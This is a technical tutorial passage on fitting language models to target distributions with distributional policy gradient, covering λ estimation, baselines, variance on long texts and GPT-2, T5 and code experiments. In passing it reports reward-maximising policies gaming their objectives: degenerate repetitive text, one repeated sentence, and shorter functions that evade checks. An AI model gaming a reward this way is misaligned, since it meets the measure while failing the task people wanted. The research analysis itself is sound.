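Mixed constraints combine the two forms. If every biography must be about a scientist and half must be about women, the exact target excludes biographies of non-scientists and multiplies the probability of each remaining biography about a woman by a finite weight. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) reports that 1.8% of the biography model's outputs were about scientists, 7.5% about women, and 0.14% about women scientists. Women were therefore 7.8% of the scientists, so their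 weight is (1.8 − 0.14)/0.14 ≈ 11.9. The target's KL divergence from the biography model is 4.02 nats for the filter plus 0.62 for the balance, or 4.64 in total.

Khalifa and colleagues used a single procedure for all cases with a distributional constraint. They kept the exponential form and let the λ for a pointwise constraint grow large, up to a cut-off. They proved that finite values of λ can approximate the exact target as closely as desired. A separate filter would be exact for the constraints known to be pointwise, but the trainer would have to identify all the texts that must have zero probability, and these are not always obvious from the list of constraints.

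### When no target exists

The theorem assumes that at least one distribution over texts the base model can produce has the desired averages. If the model's outputs never exceed 40 tokens, no weighting can give them an average length of 60.

Constraints can also contradict each other. For example, no distribution can satisfy a request for 40% biographies of women and 50% biographies of women scientists, because every biography of a woman scientist is also a biography of a woman.

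We can treat each text's feature values as the coordinates of a point. The attainable averages are the weighted averages of these points, which form their convex hull. Dymetman proves that a finite λ exists for any desired average strictly inside the hull, provided Z is finite for every λ, as it is whenever the features are bounded. No target distribution exists for an average outside the hull.

On the boundary, a target can exist, but some λ must be infinite. For example, if 40% of biographies must be about women and 40% about women scientists, the exact target must exclude every biography of a woman who isn't a scientist, even though neither percentage is 0 or 100, as it would be for a pointwise constraint.

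### Finding λ from samples

With several features we usually can't solve for λ by hand, because the answer depends on how often they occur together in the base model's outputs. Khalifa and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Sample N texts from the base model and record their feature values.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each text the weight w = exp(λ·φ(x)).
3. Calculate the weighted average of each feature, Σ w φ(x) / Σ w.
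4. Adjust λ until the weighted averages match the desired ones.

Steps 2 and 3 are self-normalised importance sampling, with samples drawn from the base model. The importance weight is P(x)/a(x), which simplifies to exp(λ·φ(x)) because P(x) contains a(x) as a factor. The search reuses the same samples for every trial value of λ, so it needs no further text generation.

Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 samples and adjusted λ by gradient descent on the squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between weighted and desired averages. They stopped when it fell below 0.01. This tolerance is loose because, with a single constraint, it allows a gap of almost 10 percentage points. A search that starts from λ = 0 with small steps could therefore stop as soon as the share of women passes 40%. With four constraints, all four could be off by almost 5 points at once, half of the 10% that the professions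 experiment specified for business and for sports.

In the simplest case, with 20,000 samples and a base rate of 7.4%, chance variation in the sample typically moves the target's true share by about 0.7 percentage points. For the women scientists, a sample of that size contains only about 28 women and 332 men, so the typical error is about 5 points.

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models* provides a check on the results, since it describes a way to draw samples very close to the target itself. For scientist biographies, those samples were 49.5% about women and 99.8% about scientists, so that λ must have been accurate. In some other cases, small errors in λ became visible. (The trained model of Khalifa and colleagues fell much further short of 50%, but that concerns how well the policy matched its target.)

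There is also a better-behaved way to search. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, maximise

λ·μ̄ − log((1/N) Σ exp(λ·φ(xₙ)))

The derivative of this expression is the desired average minus the weighted average, so its maximum is where the two agree. The expression is also concave, so standard solvers reliably find the maximum without getting stuck at a lower local maximum. The maximum value estimates the KL divergence of the target from the original model. The squared error has the same solution, but its slope can be very small when a feature is rare. In the biography example at λ = 0, the slope is 0.06 for the squared error and 0.43 for the concave expression. With the concave expression, a trainer could easily use a tolerance much tighter than 0.01.

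Neither search can succeed unless the desired averages lie within the convex hull of the sampled feature values, not just of the possible ones. Suppose we want half the texts to mention Wikileaks, a word that appeared in about 8 in 100,000 GPT-2 outputs. A sample of 20,000 has about a 20% chance of containing no example, and then no λ can raise the weighted share above zero.

Many simultaneous constraints cause the same failure even when no feature is rare. In a simulation, Smith and colleagues tried to raise independent yes/no features from 50% to 80% each, using 100,000 samples. Beyond about 30 features, the sample problem usually had no solution. With 50 features, for example, the average can reach 80% only if at least one sampled item has 40 or more of them. Only about 1 item in 84,000 has that many, and one such item is rarely enough. In a protein-design experiment with 2,500 samples,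 they had to cut the number of constraints from 99 to 15 to get a solution.

Smith and colleagues describe a second method, which accepts approximate averages. It minimises the squared error plus a chosen multiple of the KL divergence from the base model. If the trained model could represent any distribution, the optimum would again have exponential form, but it would not fully reach the desired averages. For the biographies, a multiple of 0.1 gives 39.5% women and a multiple of 0.01 gives 48.8%. The method does not require estimating λ. In the simulation, it removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, although it moved further from the base model than necessary.

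### Two features that occur together

When features are correlated, changing the weight for one changes the average of the other. Suppose the base model writes biographies in these proportions:

| | Artists | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Men | 12% | 80% | 92% |
| Total | 17% | 83% | 100% |

We want half of the biographies to be about women and half to be about artists. Alone, the first constraint would require a weight of 92/8 = 11.5 on biographies of women, and the second would require a weight of 83/17 ≈ 4.9 on biographies of artists. Applying both weights overshoots, giving 69% women and 75% artists, because women artists get both weights and most of the women are artists.

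The joint solution weights women by 8 and artists by 2. The weighted amounts are 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 for women artists, 3 × 8 = 24 for other women, 12 × 2 = 24 for male artists and 80 for other men. Women and artists each make up 104 of the total of 208.

A trainer can also reach this target in stages. Khalifa and colleagues prove that projecting the base model onto the first constraint, and then projecting the result onto both constraints together, gives the same distribution as imposing both at once. Here, balancing gender contributes 0.61 nats of KL divergence and adding the artists contributes another 0.04, which equals the 0.65 nats for the joint problem. The λ for the earlier constraints can change when new ones are added, although Khalifa and colleagues write that they can stay the same. In this example, the weight for women is 11.5 in the first stage and 8 in the second, so the old values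 are useful only as a starting point.

### What the target preserves and what it shifts

If two texts x and y have the same feature values, the factor exp(λ·φ) is the same for both, so p(x)/p(y) = a(x)/a(y). The 50% target therefore changes how often the model writes about women but not what it writes about them. If one biography of a woman is three times as likely as another under the base model, it is also three times as likely under the target distribution. This preserves the base model's fluency and variety within each category, but also its faults. If the base model mentions a spouse in 30% of women's biographies and 10% of men's, those rates stay the same in the target distribution.

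The overall frequency of anything correlated with gender can still change. Mentions of a spouse rise from 11.5% of all biographies to 20%, because half of the biographies are now about women. In the table above, balancing gender alone raises the share of artists from 17% to 38%. The size of these shifts depends on the base model. In the actual biography model, scientists were about as common among women as among men, so balancing gender would move their share only from 1.80% to 1.83%.

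A trainer can prevent an unwanted shift by adding another constraint, but only for a property that somebody has thought to measure. For example, keeping artists at 17% while balancing gender requires weights of 19.3 for women and 0.26 for artists, and the KL divergence rises from 0.61 to 0.74 nats.

The feature itself can also cause a shift, because λ reweights texts according to what the detector picks up. Khalifa and colleagues identified biographies of women by the proportion of female pronouns, in texts of about 40 tokens. A biography of a woman that contains no pronouns therefore counts as not being about a woman. Suppose this is true of a fifth of the women's biographies. The target makes the other four fifths about 6.8 times as likely and this fifth about half as likely, so its share of all biographies of women falls from 20% to 2%, even though the measured share of women is exactly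 50%. The word lists for professions also misclassify some texts, because "student" counts as science and "queen" as business and politics.

Some of these effects depend on using KL divergence. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that other divergences lead to other families of distributions, and that within a broad class of divergences only KL gives the exponential form. For a single yes/no feature, every divergence in that class gives the same target, because the probabilities of all texts with the same feature value are scaled by the same factor, which the desired share determines. The choice of divergence matters when features overlap. In the example with artists, the odds of being an artist are about 11 times as high for women as for men, both in the base model and in the KL target, where women artists make up 38% of biographies. With the chi-squared divergence,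 which averages squared differences in probability relative to the base model, the totals would be the same, but women artists would make up 33% of biographies and the odds would be about 4 times as high. Minimizing KL preserves the strength of the association between gender and profession, which a trainer may or may not want.

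## The basic gradient estimator for matching a target

To fit the policy to the unnormalised target P(x), Parshakova and colleagues derived an update that differs from REINFORCE in a single factor.

### From forward KL to a policy gradient

Only the term −Σₓ p(x) log π(x) in the forward KL depends on the policy's parameters θ, so

∇KL(p‖π) = −Σₓ p(x) ∇log π(x)

= −Σₓ π(x) (p(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x)

= −E_π[(p(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x)]

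The last two lines use importance sampling, with texts sampled from the policy. To reduce the KL, each training step of the distributional policy gradient (DPG) draws a text x from the policy and moves θ along (p(x)/π(x)) ∇log π(x).

The ratio p(x)/π(x) is the pseudo-reward. It is above 1 for texts the policy writes too rarely and below 1 for texts it writes too often. Since p(x) = P(x)/Z and Z is the same for every text, we can use P(x)/π(x) instead and adjust the learning rate to account for the constant. To compute this ratio for a sampled text, we need its feature values and its probability under both the base model and the policy.

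In the biography example, the policy starts as the base model and writes about women 7.4% of the time, and the target is 50%. We can treat this as a policy with two outcomes and one parameter, as in the earlier REINFORCE example. The pseudo-reward is 0.5/0.074 ≈ 6.76 for a woman's biography and 0.5/0.926 ≈ 0.54 for a man's. With ∇log π equal to 0.926 and −0.074, the average update is

0.074 × 6.76 × 0.926 − 0.926 × 0.54 × 0.074 ≈ 0.426

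This equals 0.5 − 0.074, the gap between the desired share and the current one. At any share s, the average update is 0.5 − s, so it shrinks as the policy improves and changes sign if the policy overshoots.

### Why the ratio is not a reward to maximise

Korbak and colleagues argue that DPG does not maximise the average of p/π, even though its update looks like REINFORCE with p/π as the reward. Because this reward depends on the policy, the gradient of its average has a second term, E_π[∇(p(x)/π(x))], which does not vanish and which DPG's update omits.

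In fact the second term cancels the first exactly, because ∇(p/π) = −(p/π) ∇log π. The cancellation is easy to understand once we calculate the quantity that the trainer would supposedly be maximising:

E_π[p(x)/π(x)] = Σₓ p(x) = 1

The average pseudo-reward is 1 for every policy that gives some probability to every text in the target, so there is nothing to maximise. In the biography example, it is 0.074 × 6.76 + 0.926 × 0.54 = 1 before training and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 at the target.

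Software must therefore treat the ratio as a constant when it differentiates. The average pseudo-reward should also stay flat however well training goes, so plotting it does not show progress, although plotting the average reward is the standard way to follow progress in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the average over a large batch falls well below its expected value, the policy is probably missing texts that carry much of the target's weight.

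A trainer must also recalculate the ratio as the policy changes. If we froze the pseudo-rewards at 6.76 and 0.54 but kept sampling from the current policy, they would be ordinary fixed rewards, and training would push the share of women to 100%.

### Sampling from a proposal

Texts can also come from some other model q, called the proposal. The same derivation with q in place of π gives

∇KL(p‖π) = −E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x)]

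provided that q gives some probability to every text in the target. Now the weights can stay fixed without causing trouble. If q is the base model, the weights are again 6.76 and 0.54, but 7.4% of the samples are about women throughout training, even after the policy has changed. At a share s, the average update is

0.074 × 6.76 × (1 − s) − 0.926 × 0.54 × s = 0.5 − s

so training stops at 50%.

Parshakova and colleagues first tried sampling from the policy and had difficulty getting it to converge. They attribute this partly to the constantly changing sampling distribution, a known problem in ordinary policy gradients. Holding q fixed for a while and then replacing it with the improved policy worked much better, and they used this version in all their experiments.

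They tested it on artificial data, strings of 30 binary digits that contain a particular pattern. With such data they could also draw true samples from the target by rejection sampling and train a second policy on them with ordinary supervised learning. DPG worked as well as supervised training. This is good evidence that the estimator is correct, though strings of 30 binary digits are far simpler than language.

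### When to replace the proposal

Parshakova and colleagues replaced q whenever the policy predicted a held-out set of real strings better than q did. That test requires data from the target. A target such as "GPT-2's biographies, but half about women" exists only as a formula, so there are no held-out examples of it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore estimate the forward KL of both models from the training samples. Their algorithm, KL-adaptive DPG, works as follows:

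1. Set the policy π and the proposal q equal to the base model.
2. Draw texts from q, and for each one move θ along (P(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x).
3. After a fixed number of texts, estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q).
4. If the policy's KL is lower, replace q with a copy of the policy. Return to step 2.

The estimates need the normalising constant, which is itself an average over the proposal:

Z = Σₓ P(x) = E_q[P(x)/q(x)]

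At the start of the biography example, P(x)/q(x) is 12.5 for 7.4% of the texts and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1.852, the value of Z from the previous section. Each round of sampling gives an unbiased estimate of Z, whichever proposal is used. Khalifa and colleagues average the estimates from all rounds, so their estimate uses every text sampled so far and benefits from later proposals being closer to the target.

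To get the KL, we write log(p/π) as log(P/π) − log Z and apply the same importance weights:

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E_q[(P(x)/q(x)) log(P(x)/π(x))]

The formula for KL(p‖q) has q(x) in place of π(x) inside the logarithm. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels log Z, and the policy is closer to the target than q is exactly when the average of (P(x)/q(x)) log(π(x)/q(x)) is positive. An error in Z therefore can't cause a wrong replacement, although it does distort the reported KL values.

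Step 3 of the published algorithm reuses the texts from step 2. The policy has just trained on those texts, so the comparison is biased in the policy's favour. Fresh samples would make the test fairer but would require generating more text.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether replacing the proposal helps by training GPT-2, with and without replacement, to include a particular word in every text. The words were "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which occur in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts, and each case was run with three random seeds. Replacement sped up convergence, and it helped more when the word was rarer. With a fixed proposal, nearly every sample lacks "Vampire" and so has a weight of zero. Once the policy has learned to use the word more often, a new proposal supplies many more useful samples. Using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the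 absolute differences in probability, to decide when to replace the proposal worked about equally well.

### The baseline

Korbak and colleagues brought the baseline from REINFORCE to DPG. For the pseudo-reward P(x)/π(x), the average is

E_π[P(x)/π(x)] = Σₓ P(x) = Z

so the update becomes (P(x)/π(x) − Z) ∇log π(x). As in REINFORCE, subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged. In ordinary reinforcement learning the average reward changes with the policy, so the trainer must keep estimating it anew. Z doesn't depend on the policy, which makes the running average over all of training a legitimate estimate. An imperfect estimate only makes the updates somewhat noisier.

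If the samples come from a proposal, we can't subtract Z alone, because ∇log π(x) doesn't average to zero over texts from another model. The baseline needs its own importance weight:

(P(x)/q(x) − Z π(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x)

The expected update is again unchanged, since E_q[(π(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x)] = E_π[∇log π(x)] = 0. The factor in brackets, the advantage, equals Z (p(x) − π(x))/q(x). It is positive for texts that are more likely under the target than under the policy, negative for texts that are less likely, and zero everywhere once the two distributions agree. The average absolute value of the advantage, divided by Z, is twice the total variation distance between target and policy, so the trainer can use it to measure progress with almost no extra computation.

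In the biography example, dividing out Z makes the baseline 1, so the pseudo-rewards of 6.76 for a woman's biography and 0.54 for a man's become advantages of +5.76 and −0.46. Both now move θ in the right direction, because the negative advantage lowers the probability of a man's biography. Without the baseline, sampling a man's biography raises its probability, and a batch of ten has a 46% chance of containing only men's biographies.

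The variance of the pseudo-reward is 0.5²/0.074 + 0.5²/0.926 − 1 ≈ 2.65. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change this variance, but it reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. The next table gives the standard deviation of a gradient estimate from a single text as training progresses.

| Share of women under the policy | Pseudo-reward, woman | Pseudo-reward, man | Noise without baseline | Noise with baseline |
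|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 6.76 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 2.50 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 35% | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The baseline makes little difference at the start of training but a large difference near the end. Without a baseline, a policy that already matches the target still receives updates of +0.5 and −0.5. These cancel on average, but in any given batch they push the policy away from the target.

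Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the average is not the best constant. The best one weights each reward by the squared size of its gradient. In this tiny example, at a share of 7.4%, that constant would be 6.30 and would remove all the noise. Practitioners rarely use it because the squared gradients of a large model take a lot of computation to estimate.

### Why long texts are harder

At the start of training, the policy is the base model, and the pseudo-reward is exp(λ·φ(x))/Z. It depends only on the features, so a biography of 1,000 words has the same pseudo-reward as one of ten words, and the variance is 2.65 for both. This changes as soon as the policy moves. The pseudo-reward is then

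p(x)/π(x) = (exp(λ·φ(x))/Z) × (a(x)/π(x))

The last factor is a product with one ratio for every token. The 50% target keeps the relative probabilities of texts within each gender, so most of the policy's word choices should stay the same. Noisy updates change them anyway because all the word choices depend on the same parameters, and these changes accumulate in the product.

Suppose at every token the base model chooses between two words with equal probability, and the policy has drifted to 55% and 45%. The ratio a/π for one token is 0.91 or 1.11. Its average under the policy is 1, and the average of its square is 0.5²/0.55 + 0.5²/0.45 ≈ 1.0101. For T independent choices these averages multiply, so the variance of the product of the T ratios is 1.0101ᵀ − 1.

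| Length in tokens | Variance of a(x)/π(x) | What 10,000 samples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.49 | 6,690 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 1,340 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | less than 1 |

At 1,000 tokens, a typical text has a ratio of about 0.007. The average is still 1, but only because very rare texts have enormous ratios. Most batches contain none of these texts, so most updates are tiny and uninformative, with an occasional huge one.

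Replacing the proposal more often brings q closer to the policy but doesn't solve this, because the weight P(x)/q(x) still contains a(x)/q(x), which depends on how far q has drifted from the base model. Capping the largest weights limits the noise, but the policy then trains towards a different distribution from the one specified. Subtracting the baseline can also add noise, because π(x)/q(x) is itself a product over tokens. With long texts and an old proposal, it may add more noise than it removes.

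The example exaggerates in one respect, since a real policy doesn't drift equally at every token. The published experiments don't test the example because they used only short texts. Khalifa and colleagues trained on texts of 25 or 40 tokens, and Korbak and colleagues on texts of 40.

### When supervised fine-tuning is enough

If the proposal remains the base model throughout training, the weight P(x)/q(x) simplifies to exp(λ·φ(x)), which doesn't depend on the policy. The update is then exp(λ·φ(x)) ∇log π(x), with x drawn from the base model. This is supervised fine-tuning on texts sampled from the base model, with each text weighted by exp(λ·φ(x)). In the biography example, each biography of a woman gets 12.5 times as much weight as a biography of a man.

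For a filtered target, the weight is 1 if a text passes the test and 0 if it fails. The trainer samples from the base model, discards the texts that fail and fine-tunes on the rest. Practitioners call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the derivation shows that it minimises the forward KL to the filtered target.

With this method, the trainer can generate all the texts in advance, reuse them for several passes, and hold some back to detect overfitting. The weights depend on a text's length only through its features. But the method works poorly when the base model rarely produces the desired texts. For a filtered target, the variance of the normalised weight is 1/Z − 1, where Z is the share of the base model's texts that pass the filter. If the filter requires the word "Wikileaks", which appears in 8 of every 100,000 texts, the variance is about 12,500.

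A trainer can therefore choose between the methods by comparing the variance from rarity with the variance from drift. For the biographies, rarity adds a variance of 2.65. The drift in the table above already adds more than that at 200 tokens, so the fixed proposal is the better choice for all but short texts. For "Wikileaks" at 25 tokens, rarity adds far more variance than drift, so the fixed proposal is the worse choice. A rare property in long texts is difficult for both methods.

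The generation times differ just as much. Khalifa and colleagues needed about 48 hours to generate a million texts. At that speed, generating 100,000 biographies would take about five hours and be equivalent to about 27,400 samples from the target, while collecting 10,000 texts that mention "Wikileaks" would take around 250 days. Current hardware is much faster, but the ratio between the two times remains the same.

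Khalifa and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning once, with the 4,600 texts from that sample that contained "amazing". They held back 500 for validation and trained GPT-2 on the rest. When the model predicted the held-out texts best, only 56% of its own outputs contained the word. Further training raised the percentage, but by then the model was memorising its examples. They take this as a hint that GPT-2 can't fully satisfy such a constraint while staying close to the original model. But the result could also have a simpler explanation, that about 4,100 short texts are too few. A run with ten times as many examples would have helped to decide between the two.

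### The 17 experiments on GPT-2

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues ran the main test of KL-adaptive DPG against reward maximisation. They took the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and imposed 17 pointwise constraints, one per experiment. Nine required a particular word, such as "US" or "Wikileaks". Four required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The last four required text that a classifier rated as positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait. A fixed reward can express pointwise constraints, which made the comparison possible.

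They compared DPG with three alternatives: REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for passing texts, REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward, and the version of PPO that Daniel Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. That version of PPO subtracts a penalty for divergence from the base model, so it has an implicit target distribution of its own.

REINFORCE with the simple reward soon satisfied the constraints almost perfectly, but its texts degenerated into strings such as "quality performance performance performance". Using P(x) as the reward kept the text fluent, since P(x) includes the base model's probability, but destroyed the variety. In the "very positive" experiment, all 10,000 sampled texts were the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" This is the expected result, because always writing the text with the largest P(x) maximises this reward. DPG's formula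 differs only in dividing P(x) by the probability of sampling the text, which reduces a text's weight as it becomes more common.

PPO with the penalty did better than either version of REINFORCE, and on average it satisfied the constraints slightly more often than DPG. But it was unstable, and in 5 of the 17 experiments its samples lacked variety. In the "very positive" case, two sentences made up 80% of its output. DPG produced the most varied texts and came closest to the target in forward KL. But many of its texts failed the constraint at the end of training, although the share that passed was still rising.

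The comparison was not entirely even. DPG used batches of 2,048 texts, while REINFORCE and PPO used 256, so DPG trained on eight times as much data for the same number of updates. The PPO runs also had a target divergence of 6 nats from the base model in every experiment, and the algorithm adjusts its penalty to keep the policy near that value. Korbak and colleagues kept this setting in their later experiments, where PPO ended between 5.9 and 6.0 nats from the base model on all six pointwise tasks. Four of those tasks require less than 3 nats, so PPO's excess divergence on them is largely a result of the setting, and a lower target might have preserved more variety. The collapse of REINFORCE with P(x) doesn't depend on such choices, because it follows from the objective.

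### What the baseline changed

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison with and without the baseline Z on ten tasks, using batches of 512 texts. Six of the tasks had pointwise constraints. The table gives the share of texts that satisfied the constraints and the forward KL from the target.

| Constraint | Passing, without baseline | Passing, with baseline | KL of base model | KL without baseline | KL with baseline |
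|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 65% | 69% | 6.02 | 2.57 | 2.10 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 75% | 77% | 8.54 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Science words | 52% | 54% | 2.79 | 2.27 | 1.78 |
| Politics words | 58% | 49% | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.01 |
| Positive sentiment | 59% | 60% | 2.06 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Negative sentiment | 52% | 51% | 2.14 | 1.72 | 1.66 |

The baseline lowered the forward KL on all six tasks, though hardly at all for sentiment. It changed the share of passing texts only slightly, and sometimes lowered it. On the same tasks, 100% of REINFORCE's texts passed, but its trained models ended 65 to 117 nats from the base model.

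The other four tasks required target proportions, alone or with a pointwise constraint. The baseline reduced the final KL from 0.74 to 0.33 for biographies balanced by gender, and from 0.53 to 0.30 for four topics with equal shares. Korbak and colleagues state that the baseline improved the KL on all ten tasks, but in their own figures the KL for sports biographies balanced by gender was 0.24 without it and 0.87 with it.

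The baseline helped more with small batches. With the baseline and 256 texts per batch, the model needed a million samples before half of its texts contained "amazing". Without the baseline, it never reached half at this batch size. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, it needed four million samples. The baseline allows more frequent updates from fewer texts, which matters because generating text takes much of the training time. Direct measurements on two tasks, with three seeds each, confirmed that the baseline made the gradient estimates less noisy.

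Some of the KL figures can't be right. The table lists a KL of 0.00 for PPO on "WikiLeaks", where only 68% of the texts passed, but a model with that pass rate must be at least ln(1/0.68) ≈ 0.39 nats from the filtered target. The figures are importance-sampling estimates, which are unreliable when the sample contains too few of the texts that contribute most to the estimate, so small differences between them mean little.

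Even so, DPG seems to fall short because it can make the desired property more common while moving the policy away from the target in other respects. Without the baseline, training on the politics list raised the share of passing texts from 7% to 58% but left the policy no closer to the target than the base model. In the gender task, the KL nearly doubled from the base model's 0.39.

For a filtered target, we can separate the two effects, because

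KL(p‖π) = ln(1/share passing) + KL(p‖π restricted to passing texts)

With the baseline, the "amazing" model has a KL of 2.10. The 31% of texts without the word account for ln(1/0.69) ≈ 0.37 of it, and the other 1.73 comes from generating the passing texts in the wrong proportions. These wrong proportions account for the larger part of the KL on all six pointwise tasks. A trainer who monitors only the share of passing texts would therefore miss most of the mismatch, even at a length of 40 tokens.

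## Setting targets for models that answer prompts

A model that translates, summarises or answers questions has a different distribution of outputs for every prompt. The base model becomes a(x|c), the probability of answer x to prompt c, and the policy becomes π(x|c). Each prompt also has its own target, p_c(x) = P_c(x)/Z_c. For example, a filtered target has P_c(x) = a(x|c) b(x,c), where the test b can compare the answer with the prompt. Here Z_c is the share of the base model's answers to c that pass the test.

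### One policy for many targets

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended DPG to this setting. Their method, conditional DPG, trains a single policy to approximate all the targets on average. If τ(c) is the probability of drawing prompt c in training, the policy minimises

L(θ) = Σ_c τ(c) KL(p_c ‖ π(·|c))

and the derivation from the previous section, applied to each prompt, gives

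∇L = −E_{c∼τ} E_{x∼π(·|c)} [P_c(x)/(Z_c π(x|c)) ∇log π(x|c)]

Because Z_c differs between prompts, the learning rate can't absorb it as it can with a single target, so the algorithm estimates it for each one:

1. Draw N prompts, and sample M answers to each from the policy.
2. For each prompt, estimate Z_c as the average of P_c(x)/π(x|c) over its M answers.
3. Shuffle all the answers. For each one, divide P_c(x)/π(x|c) by the estimate of Z_c plus a small constant ε, and move θ along ∇log π(x|c) multiplied by the result.
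4. Return to step 1.

To see why Z_c matters, suppose the base model passes the test on 50% of its answers to one prompt and 1% of its answers to another. At the start of training, P_c(x)/π(x|c) is 1 for every answer that passes. Dividing by Z_c gives pseudo-rewards of 2 and 100, so the average pseudo-reward is 1 for both prompts. If we divided by the same constant for both instead, the easy prompt would count 50 times as much as the hard one. A perfectly flexible policy would still reach every target eventually, but a real one would mostly learn from the easy prompts.

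Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can have the same bias. If a trainer samples the same number of answers for every prompt and keeps all that pass, easy prompts will be overrepresented in the dataset. Dividing each answer's weight by the number of answers kept for its prompt corrects this.

### Translation, summaries and code

Korbak and colleagues tested the method on small models of the time. For each task they used 5,000 training prompts in batches of 32, and sampled 32 answers to each prompt (64 for code). They compared conditional DPG with REINFORCE, with the KL-penalised version of PPO from the earlier GPT-2 experiments, and with a version of conditional DPG that replaced Z_c with one running average for all prompts. None of the methods used reference answers during training.

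In the translation task, T5, a Google model that converts one text into another, translated sentences from the European Parliament into French. If the English contained a number word from "one" to "nine", the French had to contain the digit. The base model met this constraint 0.6% of the time, and conditional DPG raised this to about 70% with almost no loss of translation quality. REINFORCE also met the constraint, but its translations became long strings of digits. PPO stayed so close to the base model that it barely improved.

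The test was imperfect, so a score of 100% would not have been ideal. One sentence contained the phrase "a particularly thorny question, and one that has been cause for most debate". The trained model translated it correctly, without a number, and failed because the test required a "1".

For summaries of news articles, the test required at least four named entities, such as people, places or organisations, all of them appearing in the article. Conditional DPG was the only method that steadily reduced the KL from the targets. Its summaries named more entities, a larger share of them came from the article, and the overlap with human summaries increased. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the base model had named too few entities. REINFORCE's summaries named many more, but these were often irrelevant or invented. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*,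 which shares several authors with the original paper, repeated the summary task and again found more consistent entities and a higher overlap with human summaries.

In the code task, GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, completed Python functions given their first lines. Training raised the share of functions that compile from about 40% to about 65%. Compiling tests only syntax, because Python compiles a function without running it. A second experiment trained the model to write code without violations of Python's official style guide. This reduced the average number of violations and made more functions compile, because many style violations are also syntax errors. Models trained with REINFORCE learned to write shorter functions, which offer fewer chances for mistakes.

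The version with a constant Z did clearly worse than the full method on summaries, where its KL began to rise again about halfway through training. It did almost as well on compilable code. Korbak and colleagues measured how much Z_c varied between prompts, relative to its mean, and found more variation for summaries than for code. We would expect this if the constant does harm by weighting prompts wrongly.

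### Half of the answers to each prompt, or half of all answers

All these constraints were pointwise, meaning that every answer had to pass. Korbak and colleagues left distributional constraints for prompted models to future work. These require deciding whether the target applies to the answers to each prompt or to all answers together. For example, "half of the biographies should be about women" could mean either. Pointwise constraints don't require this decision, because if every answer must pass, then every answer to each prompt must pass too.

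Under the per-prompt reading, each prompt is a separate problem of the kind solved earlier, with its own λ_c and target p_c(x) = a(x|c) exp(λ_c φ(x,c))/Z_c.

Under the pooled reading, only the average over prompts has to equal the desired value μ̄. The problem is to

minimise Σ_c τ(c) KL(p_c ‖ a(·|c))

subject to Σ_c τ(c) Σₓ p_c(x) φ(x,c) = μ̄, and Σₓ p_c(x) = 1 for every c.

Let λ be the price for the single average and ν_c the price for each prompt's total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to p_c(x) to zero gives

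τ(c) [log(p_c(x)/a(x|c)) + 1] − λ τ(c) φ(x,c) − ν_c = 0

Dividing by τ(c) and solving gives

p_c(x) = a(x|c) exp(λ φ(x,c)) / Z_c

A prompt's frequency τ(c) weights its contributions to both the average KL and the average of the feature, so τ(c) cancels and the same λ applies to every prompt. The normalizing constant Z_c still differs between prompts.

Suppose half of the prompts ask for an engineer's biography and half for a novelist's, and the base model writes about women in 2% of the engineer biographies and 20% of the novelist biographies. The odds of a woman are then 1 to 49 and 1 to 4. A shared weight w = exp(λ) multiplies these odds, giving w/49 and w/4. For the two shares to average 50%, the new odds must multiply to 1, so w² = 49 × 4 = 196 and w = 14.

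| | Base model | Per-prompt target | Pooled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on women, engineers | 1 | 49 | 14 |
| Weight on women, novelists | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Women among engineers | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Women among novelists | 20% | 50% | 78% |
| Average KL from the base model (nats) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The pooled target never has a higher average KL than the per-prompt target, since any set of targets that meets the constraint for every prompt also meets it on average. The pooled target relies on the prompts where shifting the distribution adds little KL, so novelists end up mostly women while engineers remain mostly men.

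The pooled target sometimes changes nothing. If the model writes about women in 90% of its stories about nurses and 10% of its stories about pilots, and both prompts are equally common, the overall share is already 50%, so λ = 0 and the target is the base model itself. The per-prompt reading would instead give stories about women a relative weight of 1/9 for nurses and 9 for pilots, and each prompt's target would have a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the base model.

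### Which reading to use

The per-prompt reading suits a trainer who wants to remove stereotypes, because outputs can be balanced in total and still be stereotyped, as in the nurse and pilot stories. It also suits simulated surveys, where each question has its own distribution of human answers. The pooled reading suits someone who will use all the outputs together, for instance as a synthetic dataset that should be half about women. It also suits an operator who wants at most 1% of all replies to be in French.

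Under either reading, the constraint should apply only to prompts that leave the person's gender open. The base model should remain the target for other prompts. Otherwise, a per-prompt constraint would require half of all biographies of Albert Einstein to describe a woman. A pooled constraint would do less damage, but if the base model describes Einstein as a woman in 0.1% of its answers, a weight of 14 raises the rate to 1.4%.

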